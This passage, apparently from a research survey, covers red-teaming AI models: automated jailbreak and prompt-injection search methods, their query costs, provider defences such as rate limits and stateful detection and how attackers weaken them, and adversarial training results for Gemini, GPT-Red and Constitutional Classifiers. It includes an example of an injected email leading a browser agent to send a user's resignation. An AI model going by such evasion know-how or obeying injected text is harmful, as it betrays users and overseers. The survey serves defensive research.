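| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |

The results here depend far more on the judge than on the target. Gemma's figures are probably too high because Gemma also guided the search. SafeSearch's figures are very low partly because it covers a narrower range of content. According to Gemma and LLaVA Guard, the models with safety training failed about half as often as the others, but human judges found no such benefit.

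Some of the gap between the human and automated figures comes from how the paper counted. The automated figures allow three images per prompt, while the human judges appear to have seen one. The judges also had to agree that the prompt looked innocent, and passing a moderation tool is a weak test of that. Some of the published prompts openly describe gory scenes, so the result would hardly surprise a person who typed one. The human figures are the better guide to the risk for ordinary users, and by that measure the method still outperforms its three competitors, whose reported majority rates were mostly 6% or lower.

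Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, take the position of a company testing its own image generator. They want prompts like those of real users, but nothing in their method requires the prompts to be innocent. Instead of searching for failures one at a time, they train a language model to write prompts that fail. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to minimise

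$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[E_{\text{align}}(x) + \lambda E_{\text{div}}(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts that the model writes. The first term is low when the picture matches a description of the failure. The second is the average similarity between pairs of prompts, measured with sentence embeddings. The third is a penalty for concentrating on a few prompts, and the constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

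DREAM needs no gradients from the image generator. It makes random changes in opposite directions to the parameters of the language model and compares the results. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar evolution strategy on pictures, but changed the input instead. Training DREAM took about 300 steps and 12 hours. If each comparison used one image per prompt, the published settings imply about 20,000 images, close to the budget of the September 2026 paper.

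Li, Wang and colleagues then drew 1,024 prompts from the trained model and generated three images for each. On the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5, 92.2% of the prompts for sexual content and 87.0% of those for violence produced at least one image that a classifier flagged. On versions retrained not to generate such content, the rates were between 72% and 91%. In the same tests on the unprotected model, ART's rates were 14.9% for sexual content and 29.2% for violence. ART was restricted to safe prompts, so the gap reflects DREAM's easier task as well as its better method.

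In one test, adding the similarity term to training made the prompts more varied but less successful. Average similarity between prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.58, and the success rate fell from 90.8% to 76.4%, which means about 150 fewer failures found on 1,024 prompts. The trade-off may depend on the task, since *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports almost no loss of efficiency from looking for many different solutions instead of one, in problems that included drug design.

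Whether it is worth training a prompt writer, as DREAM does, depends on how many failures the tester needs. One gradient-based method takes about 30 minutes per prompt, so DREAM becomes faster before the tester has collected 50 prompts. FLIRT has a language model rewrite prompts using feedback from earlier attempts, and DREAM was faster than FLIRT only above about 500 prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues did not compare DREAM with BRT, which also uses what it learns from one failure to find the next.

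## How much does query efficiency matter against deployed systems?

A fair comparison of DREAM with BRT would have to include the roughly 20,000 images that DREAM uses in training before it generates its first usable prompt. Published budgets often leave out such training, and they use different units. Among the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some set time limits, from thirty minutes to two weeks, while others set a fixed number of queries or stopped when the search converged.

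### Counting the full cost

Interpreting a query budget first requires knowing whether it counts prompts or outputs. A search that tries 5,000 prompts and generates five images for each generates 25,000 images in total. Someone also has to judge those images, and some methods query the target heavily before they start counting queries toward the budget.

Lee and colleagues published these counts for BRT and its competitors. With a pool of a million sentences and a budget of 20,000 queries, they come to:

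| Method | Queries to the chatbot | Calls to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, and BRT without offensiveness scores | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Most offensive inputs first, and BRT with offensiveness scores | 20,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Few-shot generator and fine-tuned generator | 1,020,000 | 1,020,000 |

The few-shot generator is a language model that takes five inputs from the pool, mostly high-scoring ones, and writes another. Both generators depend on querying the whole pool first.

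Counting the preparation queries lowers the fine-tuned generator's success rate from 12.0% to about 1%, compared with 41.2% for the best version of BRT. The generator found about 2,400 failures in its official 20,000 queries. Its preparation would also have uncovered the failures already in the pool, about 8,000 judging by the 0.8% rate for random choice, which makes about 10,400 failures in 1.02 million queries. Reusing the generator would spread the preparation queries over more tests, but even if they weren't counted at all, its rate would be less than a third of BRT's.

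The extra classifier calls cost little here, but if the judge is a large commercial model, each call can cost as much as a query. Judging errors also raise the number of queries needed to find each real failure. In the human check of BRT, the search made 2.2 queries per failure the classifier flagged, but 3.8 per flagged failure that people confirmed. For the fine-tuned generator, the figures were 5.6 and 20.

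Failed runs are easy to lose from an average. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) deals with this by charging each failed run its full budget. If $s$ is the share of runs that succeed, $\bar q$ the average number of queries in a successful run and $B$ the budget, then

$$\text{queries per success} = \bar q + \frac{1-s}{s}\,B$$

Suppose a search succeeds half the time, after 100 queries on average, and otherwise stops at 5,000. Including the failed runs, it uses an average of 5,100 queries per success.

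A success rate also means little without the query budget. *REPRO* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for its own prompt search, but cautions that this means success on every target within an iteration limit, not at a fixed query budget. Its figures for competing methods come from papers that used other judges, budgets and model versions. Even two papers that name the same closed model may have tested different systems, because providers often update their models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out.

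Finally, the searcher's own computing takes time. On one graphics card, BRT took 3 hours for 20,000 queries when it only selected sentences and 13 hours when it also edited them, so editing added about 1.8 seconds per query. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of past results, so BRT never fits one to more than 1,000 of them.

To put rough prices on all this, assume that each output costs one cent, that judging it costs another cent, and that the provider allows ten outputs a minute:

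| Prompts | One output each | Five outputs each | Five outputs each, all judged | Time for five outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | $5 | $10 | 50 minutes |
| 5,000 | $50 | $250 | $500 | 42 hours |
| 20,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 7 days |

Querying a pool of a million sentences first would add $10,000.

At these prices, money would hardly deter an attacker with a single target. A tester checking for 300 kinds of failure after each of ten model updates would need 3,000 searches, which would cost $1.5 million at 5,000 prompts per search and $30,000 at 100.

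### Is Bayesian optimisation still the efficient choice?

Since 2023, a common alternative has been to have a language model write the prompts and revise them based on the target's replies. The main advantage is how much the model has already learned before the first query. A Gaussian process over token embeddings has to find by trial which regions contain sensible text, let alone text relevant to the goal. Rando and colleagues describe searches over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

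Lee and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much prior knowledge reduces the number of queries needed. Choosing at random from the pool of a million machine-written questions took about 125 queries per failure. Using a Gaussian process to choose from that pool, without offensiveness scores, cut this to about 10. Choosing at random from a different pool, of messages that people had written to provoke chatbots, took only 4, so switching pools saved more queries than adding the Gaussian process. Using the Gaussian process with the second pool halved the number to 2.

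A language model can produce candidates like these on request. It can also learn more from each result, because it reads the reply and any error messages instead of a single number. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, *GEPA*, by using it to improve a system's instructions for ordinary tasks. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks by 12.2 points. MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, gained 5.6 points with a budget within about 10% of GEPA's. On a smaller model, GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method on five of the six benchmarks. GEPA used about 3,900 runs of the system on average, most of them to check candidates, while the reinforcement learning method used 24,000.

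Agrawal and colleagues then reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless additions to an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. Across 150 answers to 30 problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The additions were readable English, unlike the odd tokens that Maus and colleagues found. However, most responses ended with a placeholder instead of an answer, so the prompt may have disrupted the format more than the mathematics.

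Records of earlier attacks are another kind of prior knowledge, and they can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* tried 30 published attacks in order of past success, with at most five attempts per harmful request. On GPT-5.2 without added defences, 77% of the requests succeeded within five attempts, and letting a language model reorder the list for each request raised this to 79%. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordering by past success alone gave 99%, after 1.14 attempts on average. One attempt can involve several queries, and measuring the past success rates took at least 1,500 runs, because each attack had to be tried on 50 other requests. But that work is done only once, and five results would be too few to train a new surrogate well.

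None of this makes surrogates obsolete, because they can have prior knowledge too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind project, built the kernel of a Gaussian process from other models' results on the same questions:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i(x)-\bar y(x)\right)\left(y_i(x')-\bar y(x')\right)$$

Here $y_i(x)$ is the score of past model $i$ on question $x$, and $\bar y(x)$ is the average over all $N$ models. If the models that failed one question usually failed another, a new model's failure on the first raises its predicted risk of failing the second, even if the two are worded very differently. A language model then writes new questions based on the hard ones. ProEval found failures at 2 to 5 times the rate of other methods that generate tests with language models. The method needs past models that behave like the new one, and ProEval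 does not estimate performance when it finds fewer than three of them.

*AutoODD* (2025) divides the work similarly. A language-model agent proposes tests, and Gaussian processes, one for each category of description, track where failures are likely.

A direct comparison on equal query budgets exists only for harmless tasks. *BOReFT* gave each method 500 guesses to find a hidden word and scored each guess by how close it was in meaning. Its own method applies Bayesian optimisation inside the language model that writes the guesses, which can be the searcher's own model. This method found the word in 8 of 15 searches, while the best competing methods found it in 3.

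The 15 searches covered only five words, so chance could account for much of the difference. BOReFT had also trained on 3,072 other words with definitions, but a gap remained when competing methods received the same training. Results on molecule design were mixed. On one of three properties, a method that simply prompts a language model with its past attempts averaged 0.965 out of 1, while BOReFT averaged 0.645.

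None of these studies compares Bayesian optimisation with language-model search on the same deployed system with the same number of queries. The GEPA comparison had matched budgets, but none of the competing methods used a Gaussian process. For finding prompts in ordinary language, the evidence favours starting with a language model or a list of known attacks. A surrogate is more useful for choosing among the candidates once there are enough results to learn from.

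Part of the saving in queries also comes from spending more to generate each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a tester with a fixed computing budget who can have a cheap model write the test prompts, or have a model that costs 10 to 100 times as much write correspondingly fewer. In many cases, the worst behaviour the tester could expect to find was similar either way. In those cases, the more expensive model would save little money but would need far fewer queries to the target, which matters if the provider is watching for them.

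### What can providers do about repeated queries?

Each of the main measures relies on an assumption about how the searcher behaves, and each has a cost for other users.

| Measure | Assumption about the searcher | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Needs many queries and has few accounts | Delays for businesses and testers with large workloads |
| Coarser or randomised feedback | Learns from scores that the provider returns | Loss of confidence scores, or less reliable ones |
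| Filters for improbable text | Sends text that ordinary people would not write | False alarms on code, misspellings and less common languages |
| Detection of similar queries | Sends a series of related queries that the provider can link | False alarms for people who reword a request or send near-identical images |
| Account-level monitoring | Keeps using an identifiable account | Less privacy, and wrongful suspensions |

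**Rate limits** delay an attack in proportion to the number of queries it needs. At five outputs per prompt and ten outputs a minute, cutting a search from 5,000 prompts to 100 shortens it from 42 hours to 50 minutes. To make the shorter search last a week, the provider would have to lower the limit to about three outputs an hour, which few customers would accept.

**Coarser feedback** is harder to overcome with a more efficient search, because an efficient search needs informative scores. The attacks on classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries when the probabilities were hidden. Adding random noise to the scores has a milder effect. If the provider doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the searcher needs four times as many samples to get an equally precise average. Neither option protects a generator much, since the searcher can score the output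 independently.

**Filters for improbable text** assess each prompt separately, so the number of queries doesn't affect them. Searches that produce normal writing do weaken them. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for fluency to BRT, the perplexity of its test sentences fell from 133 to 94 with no loss of success. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write readable prompts for image generators. These prompts had the lowest perplexity and the highest success rate of the methods compared. A strict filter would catch gibberish prefixes but would also reject some honest users' prompts. In the Vicuna experiment, for example, GPT-2 scores were high even for good German.

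**Detection of similar queries**, known as stateful detection, began with image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed training a neural network to recognise the runs of near-identical images that black-box attacks tend to send. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) describes the general scheme as

$$C(x_t, S_{t-1}) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t)$$

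where $x_t$ is the latest query, $S_{t-1}$ is the detector's record of earlier ones, and $C$ returns 1 to reject the query. The rule $U$ then updates the record. An ordinary filter has no record, so a searcher can keep trying until something passes.

Innocent users can also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore added a check on how the classifier's probabilities change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier scores, which leaves a pattern in those probabilities that camera footage should lack. Their detector caught all the attacks in their main tests, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

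Even a 6% false-alarm rate could be too high in practice. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack and 6% of the rest were flagged, a provider would get about 60 false alarms for each attack. Ordinary traffic contains fewer look-alike images than these tests did, so the actual rate would probably be lower.

Language models make the problem harder because, as *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences* points out, honest chatbot users often send similar requests too. The detector must therefore also decide whether a group of related queries is harmful. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) looks for repeated probing and rewording across queries, and includes harmless multi-turn conversations in its tests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies the case where a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. Lee, Fang and Chang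 report that some earlier detectors failed against attacks designed with knowledge of how the detectors worked.

**Account-level monitoring** uses more signals than similarity. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) recommends that providers log prompts, responses, user IDs and times, and set alerts for unusual volumes. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that reviews a user's past queries and responses and blocks the user once enough evidence builds up. Both depend on each user keeping a stable identity. A red teamer working without the provider's knowledge would look much like an attacker.

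A simple calculation shows how fewer queries affect this kind of monitoring. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as another user to send each query in an attack. If the queries count as independent evidence, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker double with each query and pass even odds after 14. Searches of 5,000 and 100 queries are then equally exposed, but after five queries the probability is still only about 0.3%. If an attacker is only 1.1 times as likely to send each query, reaching even odds takes 97 queries, so a search of 100 only just reaches them. Cutting an attack from thousands of queries to a hundred may therefore matter less against a good monitor than cutting it from a hundred to five.

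### When does the budget stop mattering?

Against an open-weight model, query efficiency saves only time and electricity. Anyone can download the weights, so no provider can limit or log the queries. The searcher can run as many queries as the hardware allows and can also compute gradients, so a black-box search is optional.

Attackers can also use open models to reduce the number of queries they send to a closed one. For example, the aeroplane prompt carried over from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 2. Prompts often fail to transfer, but testing one takes a single query, and the search on the open model doesn't appear in the closed provider's logs.

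The query budget also hardly matters for a closed model that fails against the first or second attack on a published list, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually did. Query efficiency matters most against closed systems that withstand the known attacks and do not share the weaknesses of open models. Against those, a search that needs 100 queries instead of 5,000 makes rate limits much less effective and can weaken monitoring, but it does not help a prompt get past a check on the finished output.

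## Do models become more robust when attacks are used to train them?

An attack found in testing makes a model more robust only if several more steps succeed:

1. Someone repeats the attack on fresh samples and confirms that it causes a real failure.
2. The finding reaches a person who can change the system.
3. That person changes the model or the filters around it.
4. The change also stops attacks that played no part in making it.
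5. An adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeds less often on the changed system than on the old one.

Maus and colleagues tested only the search, both in their first experiments and with JoCo, and did not change a model or a filter in response to the prompts they found. In their work on BRT, Lee and colleagues took the first step by having people check a sample of the failures, but they made no repairs either. The evidence on the later steps comes from other research, much of it by AI companies working on their own models.

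### Adversarial training

The usual way to learn from attacks is adversarial training, which adds them to the training data along with the outputs the model should have given. For image classifiers, researchers write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the picture, and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes. The loss $L$ is high when the model gets the label wrong. The inner part finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for the current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

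In practice, the training program uses a short gradient attack to alter each picture in a batch, then updates the model's weights using the altered pictures. It attacks the updated model with the next batch, so the attacks adapt as the model changes.

A version that takes less work collects attacks once and trains on that fixed collection, but this can change which model a developer chooses. Suppose one candidate fails 5% of the time against each of two recorded attacks, but 90% of the time against a third that nobody has recorded. Another candidate fails 20%, 20% and 25% of the time. A developer who knows only the recorded attacks would pick the first candidate. The second is much better under the formula's worst-case measure, because its highest failure rate is 25% rather than 90%.

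*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that training image classifiers on fixed or weak attacks quickly failed once attackers adapted. Only optimising the attacks inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. For example, Square Attack defeated a handwritten-digit classifier whose training had covered a different type of change to the image.

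### Why prompts are harder to train against

Almost every part of the formula is hard to apply when the input is a prompt. The set $\Delta$ has no obvious boundary, because a harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt. The limit on changes to images allowed researchers to build certified defences, which guarantee that no permitted change can alter the answer. Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences for language models.

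The inner search also takes a lot of compute. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find one string of 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries for a single training example. Searches that write ordinary sentences can still need hundreds of runs per task. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for producing thousands of examples. Many developers instead train a language model to write attacks, as in DREAM, which spreads the compute used for training over many examples.

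The training objective also has to reward helpful answers to harmless requests. If it only penalised successful attacks, a model could minimise its loss by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

### Training Gemini to ignore injected instructions

One of the most informative before-and-after tests concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI agent reads. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward its user's private data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions.

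The team first created varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email. Three automated attacks then searched for injected text that worked, and a fourth program used the results to generate thousands more examples. For each successful attack, the team produced a response that ignored the injected text and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on these pairs and added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar.

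The team then reran the three searches on the new model. The table shows how often the best attack from each search made the model send out a passport number.

| Tool misused | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
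| Calendar (not in training) | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by 47 percentage points on average, and by almost the same amount for the calendar as for email. This average overstates how well the training generalised to an unfamiliar tool, because Beam Search accounts for most of the fall on the calendar. Beam Search adds strings of random tokens, much like the gibberish that Maus and colleagues' search produced, and the new model almost always ignored them. TAP, in which one language model rewrites readable text and another discards the weaker versions, was nearly as successful on the calendar as before. Against an attacker who chooses whichever method works best, the training therefore improved protection of the calendar by only about 5 points.

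The training did not make TAP's searches longer either. TAP's best attacks on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries for each tool, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

Before running the new searches, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools absent from the training data. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at this less demanding test.

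The comparison has two weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. The team also used the same three search methods to produce the training data and to test the result, so the test does not show how the model would do against a new method. They found no noticeable loss of ability after adversarial training, and the model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models, but such a score does not measure how often a model wrongly ignores a legitimate instruction.

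A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, was much simpler and worked better on the calendar. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning could also stop users from deliberately sharing their own data and may fail against attacks with more steps.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

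OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which an automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and released it to all users of the browser. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before or after the change, and OpenAI says prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

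*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) reported figures for a much larger version of the loop. The researchers trained a language model to attack a group of other models while those models learned to resist. This is closer to the formula for image classifiers than training on a fixed collection of attacks, because the attacks change as the defenders improve.

In each round, the attacker receives a goal and one place where it may write, such as a search result. It tries drafts on a defender, reads the results and submits a final version. A program rejects attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. Training then updates both.

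In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses gave the attacker an incentive to vary its attacks. Defenders also became more robust, and did so faster, when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a fixed one.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. For one test, the team divided successful attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area of use, and everything to do with coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

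In another exercise, GPT-Red could query each model and adapt its attacks. Its success rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, to less than 4% against GPT-5.6. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against an unchanging defender did better against that defender than against others. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because GPT-Red hadn't trained against GPT-5.6, and an attacker that had would be a harder test.

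The largest gain was against attacks in which injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, so the result is better evidence that models learn to resist known attacks than that they can resist new ones.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection from a 2025 competition, by the team's count after it corrected one grading error. People wrote those attacks against older models, so this test replayed old attacks, like the one that would have misled the Gemini team.

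### Training filters on attacks

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two for Anthropic's models, one for prompts and one that checks answers as the model writes them. The team described permitted and forbidden content in ordinary words. Language models then generated examples of both kinds, reworded them in many ways, and produced new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.

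In automated tests with attacks absent from the training data, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the filters and 14% without them. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. But that prototype refused far more legitimate requests than the later version, so the results do not show that either system had both a low refusal rate and resistance to human attackers. The exercise also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. The surrounding software briefly kept showing text after the filter had flagged an answer.

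In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the filters, repaired them and tested them again. New tests showed that attackers could disguise a request and its answer so that neither looked harmful on its own. The team fixed this by having one classifier read the answer together with the prompt. This needed no special training, because the existing type of prompt classifier could already do it. The attacks therefore led to a better design without being used for extra training.

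People then attacked the new system. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The third system is a version of the second that uses less computation, because a small classifier screens all conversations and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries |
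|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Answer read together with prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust, there would be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the second. Pooling the second and third systems lowers the chance of a result at least this favourable to about 8%. The questions and payments also changed for the third system. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme later broke that system using automated tools and considerable effort.

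The results on unnecessary refusals are clearer. The final version, which also uses signals from inside the guarded model, flagged 0.05% of ordinary conversations, and some of those flags may have been correct. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. A defence can therefore become more robust and refuse fewer requests at the same time, at least when it covers a few narrow subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

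The evidence for image generators is less encouraging. In the tests described earlier, most of DREAM's prompts still worked on retrained models, and human judges saw no benefit from the extra safety training given to two other models. However, the models had received their safety training before these tests, so the results don't show what would happen if developers trained on the newly found prompts.

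### When more attacks do not help

He et al. tested whether a better attacker produces better training data by comparing two programs that learn to write prompt injections, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026). Both attacked two small open models on the same 560 tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two were nearly equal.

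The team then trained each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of the model's own correct behaviour on clean tasks. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks not used in training, two of which adapted to the model. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack.

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
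|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks led to a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others are differences of one or two tasks out of 40, so the safest conclusion is that finding more attacks did not reliably help.

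He and colleagues think both programs found a few strategies and kept reusing them. RL-Hammer can be rewarded for varied wording, measured by BLEU or by the distance between embeddings, but it can earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. BRT's Self-BLEU limit has the same weakness. A model trained on many rewordings of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

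To measure how varied the strategies were, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, then scored how well the list explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at around 0.20. PIPETTE, the team's own method, rewards attacks that succeed in ways the list cannot yet explain, and reached about 0.60.

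Adaptive attacks succeeded against models trained with PIPETTE between 0% and 10% of the time on the same benchmark, and the models did ordinary tasks nearly as well as before. PIPETTE also trains the model with feedback on individual tokens, not only on whole tasks, so the low rates cannot be attributed to variety alone.

Without that change, training often made the models much worse at ordinary tasks. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of 97 tasks that contained no attack. After reinforcement learning, it completed 54.6% when trained with RL-Hammer's attacks and 60.8% when trained with PISmith's. After imitation, the figures were 49.5% and 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to between 25.8% and 29.9% with reinforcement learning, and to about 16% with imitation. A model that completes fewer ordinary tasks will probably complete fewer of an attacker's too, so the low attack success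 rates after imitation may partly reflect lost ability.

### What stronger attackers found

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the twelve defences involved training models on attacks, and the new attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each. The training attacks for all three came from a mixture of simple rules and optimisation. The other nine defences relied on carefully worded instructions, separate filters or information hidden from the attacker.

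The attacks used familiar methods, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model generates candidate changes. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one person succeeded. So a defence that survives an automated search may still fail against people.

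These results show that the published tests were too weak, but they provide little evidence of how much a defence slows down an attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power and did not try to measure the effort an attack needs. A defence that forces an attacker to make many more queries could still be useful on a service that limits or monitors queries. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks, but they argue that a defence should not count as secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on a cluster of graphics cards.

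Later work has found similar results. *PISmith* tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that they could not combine high usefulness on ordinary tasks with resistance to adaptive attacks. Such tests are difficult to run on strong models, because an attacker that fails on every attempt gets no feedback to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) therefore trains the attacker on a series of progressively more robust models. The resulting attacks still worked against leading models and defences in September 2026. The paper suggests using the attacker for adversarial training, which would test whether a stronger attacker produces a stronger defence. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones. The paper proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence.

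### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues are the most pessimistic. They argue that research on attacks and defences for language models is not making real progress because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Someone who hardens a chatbot has to decide what counts as harm, search an unlimited set of prompts for the worst one, and check that the model is still useful for an open-ended range of tasks.

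Evaluation can also overstate how well a defence works. If a developer's filter resembles the judge that scores the test, the filter will block the answers the judge would have marked as harmful. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even if the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues consider four opposing views. The first is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. They agree that research on real weaknesses is valuable when the potential harm is clear. But they want researchers to say whether they aim to expose such weaknesses or to advance scientific understanding, since the second aim calls for problems they can define and measure precisely.

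Some argue that a chatbot has an easier job than a classifier because it only has to avoid certain outputs. Others argue that layers of safeguards may reduce failures enough without a full solution, and cite systems like Anthropic's classifiers. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that complicated and partly secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

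The last opposing view is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved. The Gemini results for the calendar tool fit this, since the average success rate fell by 47 points but the best attack's rate fell by only about 5. For email, the best attack's success rate fell by 46 points, which is stronger evidence that the worst case improved. GPT-5.6's result of under 4% is also a large improvement against an attacker that could adapt, although it comes from one company's attacker and one set of scenarios.

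For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller problems with clear limits, such as attacks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. Maus and colleagues' four-token prefixes come close to this, because the set of permitted prompts is finite and a classifier defines success. A researcher could retrain an image generator on the prefixes that TuRBO finds, repeat the search with the same budget and compare the success rates.

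## Who gains when an attack tool is published?

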